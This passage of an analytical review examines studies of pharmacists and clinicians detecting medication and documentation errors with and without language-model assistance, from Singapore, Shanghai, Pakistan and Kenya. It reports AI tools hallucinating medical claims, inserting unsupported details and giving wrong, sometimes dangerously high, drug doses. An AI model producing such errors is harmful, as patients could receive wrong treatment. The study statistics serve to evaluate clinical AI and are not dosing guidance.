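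The team adapted the errors from hospital records of mistakes that pharmacists had caught or staff had reported. Such records would seldom include errors that pharmacists there usually overlook, so the errors in the set may have been easier for pharmacists to catch than those in a full sample.

Four of the pharmacists had two to five years of experience, and two had more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight cases without the model and seven or eight different cases with it, so nobody could reuse a remembered answer. The order of the rounds was random, and they were at least a day apart. Pharmacists had 90 minutes per round, or about 12 minutes per case, and could consult their hospital's guidelines. In the round with the model, its written review was attached to each case, so pharmacists saw its advice from the start, whereas Goddard's GPs had to answer first.

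At least one pharmacist and one doctor from the panel assessed every case to set the reference standard, and a third member settled disagreements. A pharmacist or model got credit for an error only by naming the medicine, identifying the problem and proposing an acceptable remedy that posed no significant risk to the patient. This test was stricter than the one for the Australian students, who could succeed by leaving out the dangerous medicine.

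### Errors found and false suggestions

| | Pharmacists alone | Model alone | Pharmacists with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Serious errors found | About 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| False suggestions per 100 planted errors | About 42 | About 95 | About 46 |

Precision is the share of reported problems that the panel agreed were real. The last row is an estimate calculated from the precision and the share of errors found. The 44% for serious errors is also an estimate, based on the abstract's statement that pharmacists with the language model did 1.5 times as well as pharmacists alone.

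The pharmacists missed 54% of the errors unaided and 39% with the model. The share they caught was 15 percentage points higher with the model, a relative increase of 33%. Without the unaided result for comparison, a reader might conclude from the 39% miss rate that the workflow had failed.

Six pharmacists are too few to establish that gain. Ong and colleagues compared the three modes in a single test and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.38). If the modes were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 38% of the time. If the published standard deviations describe the spread between the six pharmacists, the true effect of the model could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 40. This rough range, like the researchers' own test, treats the two rounds as if different people had done them. Comparing each pharmacist's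 two scores would have used the design better, but a firm answer would still need many more pharmacists.

The abstract presents the combination as the best performer and omits the p-value. At least one later paper has repeated this stronger claim. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding significantly higher detection with the combination than with either alone.

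If the gain is real, it is unusual, because a human with AI advice more often performs somewhere between the human alone and the AI alone. The pharmacists seem to have contributed by filtering out the model's false suggestions. The model made nearly two false suggestions for every error it found, but pharmacists who read its advice made hardly more false suggestions than pharmacists working alone. A doctor would also normally have to accept a pharmacist's false suggestion before it became a false correction.

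The filtering may also have removed some good advice. If the pharmacists and the model had missed errors independently, and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion, together they would have found about 74% of the errors. They found 61%. The gap could mean that both tended to miss the same errors, that pharmacists rejected correct suggestions, or that they searched less carefully because the model had already reviewed the case.

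### Wrong doses

Pharmacists found 52% of the dosing errors on their own but 43% with the model. Dosing errors were among the most common in the cases. In every other category, pharmacists found more errors with the model.

Ong and colleagues point out that recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals, and that the model was trained on general data, not on curated or up-to-date dosing guidelines. A pharmacist with the right local guideline open could therefore have deferred to a confident but wrong answer. The researchers compare this with an earlier finding that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

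Their results don't establish that explanation. Pharmacists could have followed wrong advice about a dose, or they could have skipped a check because the model flagged no problem. Telling these apart would require comparing cases where the model's advice was right, wrong or missing. The drop could also be due to chance. Each round would have included roughly 100 planted errors across the six pharmacists, and if a quarter of those errors concerned doses, a fall of nine percentage points would be only two or three errors.

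An earlier version of the study gives some reason to take the drop seriously. In the preprint *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), performance with the model also declined for dosing errors, as well as for drugs prescribed without a reason. The team suspected at the time that the model had trouble reading dose tables in the drug documents it received. The model that the pharmacists used in 2025 received no such documents, and dosing results still fell, so the tables can't be the whole explanation. However, the two studies may share some cases, so the second may not be fully independent confirmation.

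An average across all categories can hide a loss like this, and losses in dosing are dangerous. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium, notes that even a small error in a potassium dose can cause a fatal heart rhythm. A hospital that adopted the model because of the overall 61% could catch more interactions and duplicated drugs but miss more wrong doses.

### Whether the model did worse than the pharmacists

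In their review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026), Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues state that the model alone performed worse than the pharmacists. They treat this as evidence for using such models to assist pharmacists rather than replace them.

In the published figures, the model found 51% of all the planted errors and the pharmacists found 46%. For serious errors, the rates were 52% and about 44%. With six pharmacists, neither difference is large enough to show that the model was better.

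The review is right if false suggestions are counted. The model's precision was 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the pharmacists. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, was 0.42, compared with 0.45. (For pharmacists and the model together, the abstract gives an F1 of 0.59 and the results section gives 0.49. The published precision and detection rate produce 0.59.) A hospital using the model alone would have caught about as many errors as one using a pharmacist alone, but its doctors would have dealt with more than twice as many mistaken queries.

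The 51% may also slightly overstate how well the model finds errors. The team ran five models on all 40 cases and chose the best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of its lead could have been luck with those cases. The weakest, Google's Gemini Flash, found 16% of the errors. Supplying hospital guidelines and drug monographs improved the other four models but not Claude, which found 49% with them.

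### The 2024 version without a pharmacist-alone result

In the preprint, three pharmacists with less than two years' experience used advice from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to review 23 cases containing 61 errors. The system alone found 31.1% of the errors, and the pharmacists with its advice found 54.1%. Ong and colleagues concluded that the system significantly improved error detection when junior pharmacists used it, but they gave no figure for the pharmacists working alone.

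Their comparison shows that a pharmacist with the system did better than the system alone, but it doesn't show whether the system helped the pharmacist. The 46% from the later study can't settle this, because it came from different pharmacists, most of them more experienced, and a larger set of cases.

### Newer models working alone

Most of the models in the 2025 study date from 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. More recent tests suggest that models have become very good at noticing that something is wrong with a prescription, but are less reliable at identifying the problem and deciding what to do about it.

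*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM system on the records of 277 real patients in north-west England, chosen to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. The system flagged every patient who had a medication problem, and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and the right responses to them in only 46.9% of patients. A reviewer who assumed that the flagged problem was the only one, or that the proposed response was right, would often have been mistaken. Whether 46.9% is a good result depends partly on how pharmacists would have scored on the same patients.

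Newer models still make some basic mistakes when they choose medicines themselves. *RxEval* (2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recommending medication. In some of the failures it describes, these two models did not account for an allergy or a current medicine stated in the record. In others, they did not infer from laboratory results that a patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescription needed adjusting. An ordinary allergy alert might catch the first kind of mistake, but the second is harder for a reviewer to spot because the draft gives no sign that anything needs adjusting.

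At least some widely used products still make dosing errors. OpenEvidence is an AI search and decision-support tool that, according to the company, almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found mistakes in the tool's dosing of a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. In response to a question about managing a miscarriage, the tool also summarised research that did not apply. These examples don't establish an error rate, but they come from university researchers examining someone else's product.

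Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors and hospitals, has published a less independent test. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's research found many dosing errors by general-purpose models and better results from its new dose-checking tool, DoseCheck. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes the tool's launch as part of an effort to compete on clinical reliability. The finding about general-purpose models may well be right, but the claim that DoseCheck does better needs independent testing.

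Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Human-Level and Beyond* introduced the RxBench benchmark in late 2025 because prescription review had no standard one, but researchers still use their own material. For example, *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions with official answers from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. Such tests can rank models on the same questions, but a ranking can't show how much any of them would help a working pharmacist.

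### Pharmacists with a newer model in Shanghai

Liu and colleagues measured pharmacists' performance with and without a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of these inappropriate. Each junior pharmacist reviewed half of the prescriptions unaided and the other half with the model's advice, and the researchers pooled the results. The model was fairly small, ran on the hospital's own server and received the official package insert for each drug.

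| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions missed | 28 of 62 (45%) | 0 of 62 | 1 of 62 (2%) |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged | 9 of 151 (6%) | 15 of 151 (10%) | 5 of 151 (3%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | – | 1.12 minutes |

The unaided miss rate of 45% is not far from the 54% in Singapore, but it fell to almost zero with the model's help. The pharmacists also dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms, along with one correct warning. They accepted 86% of the model's alerts, 61 correctly and 5 wrongly.

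These prescriptions were much simpler than the Singapore cases, with a median of two drugs compared with 13. Of the 67 errors, 51 were mismatches between a drug and the recorded diagnosis, some of which may have been gaps in the record rather than dangers to the patient. None was a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The number of dosing errors found rose from 5 of 11 to all 11, perhaps because the model was given the relevant insert. But neither the pharmacists nor the model had the patients' kidney results, so the study could not test the dose adjustments that make hospital prescribing difficult.

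The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that calculation treats each prescription as separate evidence. The same two pharmacists, each with only one or two years of experience, did all the reviews. The result is strong evidence about how those two performed on prescriptions like these, but much weaker evidence about pharmacists in general.

Errors were also unusually common, at 29% of prescriptions. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 65% of the model's alerts would be false alarms, compared with about 20% in the study. Pharmacists who saw mostly false alarms might start to dismiss more of the correct alerts.

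The model flagged every inappropriate prescription, so the pharmacists never had to catch an error it had missed. Their 2% miss rate therefore covers only flagged errors, and can be compared with the 8.3% among students with correct alerts. They also spent about half as long on each prescription. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could come to rely on the alerts and check unflagged prescriptions too little, and they recommend regular audits of those prescriptions.

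## Clinicians checking text and advice written by AI

In Singapore and Shanghai, a model helped pharmacists look for errors in prescriptions. When an AI system writes the draft, the clinician has to find the system's own errors. Three studies from 2026 tested how well clinicians do this with medical information, diagnostic advice and discharge summaries. None covered prescribing, although mistakes in any of these texts can lead to a wrong prescription.

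### False statements in medical information

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present made-up claims as fact. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in the September 2026 issue of npj Digital Medicine that tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In simulated encounters, the clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

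The clinicians' miss rate was therefore 84%, compared with 49% for the Australian students without alerts and 54% for the unaided pharmacists in Singapore. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that text is harder to check when an AI system wrote it. The students could check a short list of medicines against a patient history, but someone reading a page of plausible medical information may have nothing to check a false sentence against, whoever wrote it.

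Ashoo does not report two baselines that would make the 15.8% easier to interpret. The first is how many of the same false statements these clinicians would have found in a colleague's text. Finding 16% there too would suggest that they were poor at checking in general, whereas finding 50% would suggest that they missed more because of something about the AI text or their attitude to it. The second is how well they would have handled the same encounters without GPT-4o, since clinicians also hold false beliefs.

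The 13% of clinicians who found no hallucinations may have been unlucky rather than careless. If every clinician had a 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination and saw 12 of them, about 13% would miss them all by chance. If each saw 20, only about 3% would, so a figure of 13% would suggest real differences between clinicians.

The lack of any effect of clinical stakes matters more for prescribing, because people who trust human review tend to assume that clinicians check most carefully where a mistake could do most harm. But readers give a dangerous statement extra attention only if they first suspect that it is wrong. This problem may not be limited to AI text, since the unaided pharmacists in Singapore were no better at finding serious errors than errors in general.

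### Physicians with sound or flawed advice

Ashoo also reports a randomised trial, published in NEJM AI in April 2026, in which physicians who saw some wrong AI advice were 76% accurate and a control group was 90% accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, states that the control group received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unmodified. The 14-point gap is therefore between physicians given sound advice and physicians given partly flawed advice, and no group worked without AI.

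The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they meant the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

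| | Sound advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (main outcome) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 76% and 90% refer to the physicians' choice of the most likely diagnosis, a gap of 14 points before statistical adjustment and 18 after. The main outcome is a broader score covering the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Its gap is also 14 points, but only after adjustment.

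Under the registered scoring plan, a reasonable but second-best diagnosis earned half marks, so 76% does not necessarily mean that physicians were right 76% of the time. It is probably close, because the published standard deviations are almost as large as they would be if every answer had scored either zero or full marks.

The average over all six cases understates the effect of the wrong advice, because only three cases contained it. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, and those cases were no easier than the others, the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 62% on the three flawed cases, a fall of about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their scores on the flawed cases would have fallen by about 41 points.

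These estimates still combine the benefit of sound advice with the harm of wrong advice, as comparing correct and wrong alerts would have done in the experiment with students. If unaided physicians would have scored 85% on the flawed cases, wrong advice lowered their score by about 23 points. If they would have scored 62%, wrong advice had no effect on their score, and the whole gap arose because sound advice helped the control group.

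An earlier trial by the same team gives a rough idea of how physicians would have scored without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan scored 42.6% for diagnostic reasoning with conventional resources alone and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. LUMS, the Lahore university where the researchers work, states that these physicians, like those in the later trial, had 20 hours of training. If physicians in the later trial would also have scored 43% without AI, even those given flawed advice did far better than that.

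But the two trials differ too much for that comparison. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, 13.5 points above those who used the model in the earlier one, so the later cases may have been easier or the ready-made recommendations more helpful. If unaided physicians would also have scored 13.5 points higher in the later trial, their baseline would be about 56%. Applying the same calculation to the diagnostic reasoning score again gives about 62% for the cases with wrong advice. These estimates are too rough to show whether wrong advice was worse than none.

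A baseline from another country could change the answer again. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve American physicians' diagnostic reasoning. If sound advice does little to improve physicians' performance, a gap like the one in Pakistan would mostly reflect harm from flawed advice.

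Every participant in the trial had AI training and access to medical resources, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that these made no difference to automation bias. Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores despite their 20 hours of training, but an untrained group might have done worse.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which came from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The warnings may work less well in practice, because other models should easily disagree with a deliberate error but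 may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. This trial also had no group without AI advice.

Some experiments have found that wrong AI advice can be worse than none. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and compared correct and misleading AI explanations with no explanation. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the baseline, though correct advice helped a great deal. How much harm wrong advice does depends on the people and the task.

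### Errors left in emergency discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells the patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and often which medicines to continue. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted in October, describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Clinicians either assembled the discharge documents from standard templates or edited drafts written by a language model. The analysis covered 59 cases with templates and 58 with AI drafts.

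| Mistake in the AI drafts | Number present | Number clinicians caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 73% |

The clinicians missed 45% of the two kinds of mistake combined. This is close to the rates at which students and pharmacists missed human errors, but it does not describe either row of the table well. If the model had made fewer unsupported additions and more wrong expansions, the combined miss rate would have been higher even if the clinicians had checked just as carefully.

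A doctor who has just examined a child can easily spot a symptom in the draft that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it usually produces an ordinary medical phrase, and the draft no longer shows the shorthand that would raise a doubt. The same could happen with medicines. "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, so a draft with the wrong one would still name a real, correctly spelled drug. Yesil does not report medication errors separately, so neither miss rate can be applied to drugs and doses.

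None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%.

The group using templates shows what the records look like without an AI draft, but not how many of the same 44 mistakes the clinicians would have caught in a colleague's summary. Clinicians who use a template may also leave abbreviations as they are, in which case the model introduced a kind of error that hardly existed before.

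Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but as Yesil points out, the number of edits gives no information about the errors that remain. A hospital could therefore mistake frequent editing for careful checking. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised details such as drug doses in AI-drafted notes. They do catch some apparent dosing errors, but here too we can't tell from their edits what share they catch.

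Reviewers' reports also leave out the errors that reviewers miss. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. If they noticed only 15.8% of hallucinations, as the junior clinicians with GPT-4o did, and no summary had more than one, about 13% of the summaries contained a hallucination. The Stanford physicians probably noticed more than that, because they were more senior and were writing about patients in their own unit, but their reports don't show how much more. English ward pharmacists' counts of prescribing errors had the same problem.

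### An AI system's errors and a colleague's errors

Checking AI text could be harder than checking a colleague's work because the errors may be different, or because clinicians, knowing that AI wrote the text, may read it differently.

Ashoo explains why some AI errors take so long to find. To check an answer with references, a physician has to confirm that each source exists and contains the claim, then that the model has interpreted it correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last can mean doing the whole task again, because the recommendation may be wrong even when every citation is accurate. The physician also cannot rely on the model's explanation of its reasoning, because the model generates that text too, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

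Fluent writing may also hide errors. A model's guess can be worded as confidently as a fact, without the hesitation or gaps that might show a colleague is unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely with language models than with older software, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

There is some evidence that people are more lenient towards human authors. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, fallacious comments scored 3.35 on average when the label said a human had written them, 2.48 when it said AI and 2.35 in the control group. Only the human label made readers less critical than the control group. These were not clinical texts, and a junior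 doctor might treat an AI draft quite differently from a consultant's draft. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that clinicians check AI text less carefully than a colleague's.

Clinicians may also respond to differences in the text even when no label says who wrote it. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which a physician had written. They gave the two kinds similar marks for correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones, perhaps because the AI summaries were less complete.

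The high miss rates in the three 2026 studies are good evidence that clinicians overlook many AI errors, but not that AI has made them worse at checking. The studies lack two comparisons that would help test this. Giving clinicians identical drafts containing errors, and telling half of them that a colleague was the author, would measure the effect of the label. Measuring any difference between the errors that colleagues and models make would require real errors from both, with an expert panel to establish how many there were.

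### Finished documents with and without AI

A clinician can miss many of a model's errors and still produce a better document than they would have written alone. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) tested this at Kyoto University Hospital in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, and they included a clinician-only group, which many studies lack. Eight physicians edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch, all using the same six simulated eye patients. Ophthalmologists then rated each document out of 10 without being told which group it came from.

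| | Clinician alone | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letters | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored higher than either the clinicians or the model alone. This fits the pattern in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, because the model, Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was weaker than the physicians at this task. A hospital with a stronger model can't assume that its clinicians would improve the drafts as much.

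In the main analysis, the advantage over clinicians working alone was statistically significant for referral letters but not for discharge summaries. Editing did not save a significant amount of time on either kind of document. One ophthalmologist rated all the documents for each case. The raters correctly guessed the group for more than half of the clinicians' documents, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores. The department had also helped develop the software.

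A study of emergency discharge notes in South Korea found a smaller improvement. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, AI drafts edited by physicians scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes the physicians wrote by hand. But the physicians wrote up the same patients by hand before they edited the drafts, which may have helped them spot mistakes. The edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 compared with 4.34).

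Both studies asked experts to rate whole documents, and a document can get a high rating even if it contains a wrong dose. A hospital that wanted to use such a workflow for prescriptions would also have to count the dangerous errors in the drafts and how many remained after a clinician signed off.

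## Kenyan clinics where AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a clinician examines the patient and chooses the treatment. A language model checks the notes during the visit, but the clinician has the final say. In AI prescription pilots in Utah, by contrast, the AI makes the decisions and physicians approve them.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year's supervised internship and treats patients without a doctor present. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the tool that checks the officer's work. Whenever the officer finishes a main field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult sends the notes so far and a summary of Kenyan guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns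 a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

In one case, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea whose stool test had found no parasites. The tool showed a red alert with advice to stop the drug, and the officer did. The tool can also prompt a clinician to look for something not yet in the notes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. Because his heart was beating fast, a yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check it. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

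### Error rates with and without AI Consult

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 of its clinics. The other half worked without it, forming the study's no-support condition. Korom and colleagues report results for 39,849 visits, but their two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, which would produce the published total, so 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

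The slip hardly matters, because the error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment each from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For example, an unnecessarily broad antibiotic scored 2 for treatment, and an antibiotic with no recorded reason scored 1.

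| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The absolute rates are estimates calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. For treatment, avoiding one error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points. The relative reduction was 12.7%, so the original rate was about 57%.

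Even with AI Consult, physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The share of visits with an inappropriate medicine was 59.4% without the tool and 52.3% with it, but the share with a wrong dose did not improve (13.7% and 14.1%). These rates are not comparable with the 8.9% in the EQUIP study, because they count visits rather than medication orders and the physicians defined errors more broadly.

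UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high baseline and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups and would not create one.

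A bigger concern is that the tool changed the notes the physicians were rating. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified. If an officer adds that the patient's tonsils were covered in pus, a physician reading the note is more likely to accept an antibiotic.

The study was also not independent. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper. OpenAI paid for the work, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who did the ratings.

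### Treatment failure in the 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI Consult also improved patients' health. This trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though it gave Penda free computing credits. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

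The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, so all of an officer's patients were in the same arm. This meant that no officer had to switch between the two conditions and forget what the tool had taught them. Officers in the control arm may still have learned from an earlier version of the tool, which Penda had offered since February 2024.

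The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which arm the patient was in.

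Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. Readers could get opposite impressions from two accounts of the trial, because the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while NPR reports a 23% decrease in failures.

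### How the raw and adjusted results can differ

The two results can point in opposite directions if the arms treated different shares of their patients at clinics where failure was common. In this invented example, AI reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
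| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The combined rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients attended Clinic B, where patients did worse with or without AI. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem, and adjusting statistically for clinic does roughly the same.

The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or publish the number of failures at each clinic, so the clinic mix is a likely but unproven cause. Differences between individual officers, which the analysis also took into account, may have contributed too.

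The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured AI, although some of that agreement comes from the statistical model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The result is still fragile because there were only 196 failures across the 16 clinics. The AI arm also lost 61 patients to follow-up and the control arm lost 29, and a few failures among those patients could have shifted the estimate.

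### Prescribing in the trial

The trial measured antibiotic prescribing in patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, and the use of malaria drugs.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients prescribed an antibiotic | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Feverish patients treated correctly, including by withholding an antibiotic | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Poor-quality or unsafe prescriptions where an antibiotic was appropriate | 14 of 48 (29%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
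| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Unsafe antibiotic prescriptions fell from 29% to 17% with AI. That drop would matter a great deal if it is real, but it is based on 19 prescriptions and could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the odds of an unsafe prescription with AI could be anywhere from 84% lower to about 60% higher. The share of feverish patients who got the right treatment was slightly lower with AI, and that difference could easily be chance too.

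The physicians' ratings of the notes improved more clearly. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with AI (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). The ratings had five levels, and the odds ratio compares the odds of scoring above any given level, so it does not mean that 71% more plans were appropriate.

The ratings may have improved more clearly than the prescribing measures because they covered far more patients. But the panel judged written notes, so, as in the 2025 study, better documentation may explain some of the improvement.

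### Correct warnings that clinicians did not follow

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%.

Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases (716 decisions). Officers had followed the advice only partly or not at all in at least 521 of those 716, even if the panel objected every time they followed it fully, so most of the problem was neglect of advice rather than excessive trust in it.

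The Australian students overrode only 8.3% of correct alerts, but their alerts were simpler to act on. At Penda, following a red alert could mean taking a fuller history, ordering another test and prescribing a different medicine, and an officer who did two of the three would count as partly following it. The panel also may not have known about reasons the officer didn't write down, such as the patient being unable to pay for a test.

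The 2025 study shows more directly that the alerts achieved little at first. Penda also ran the model in the background for officers without AI Consult, recording alerts they never saw. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so officers who saw the alerts were fixing about as many of the problems as those who didn't.

Penda then coached its officers, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked. The unresolved rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The relative reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The later trial added no incentives for using the tool, which may help explain why so many officers did not use good advice.

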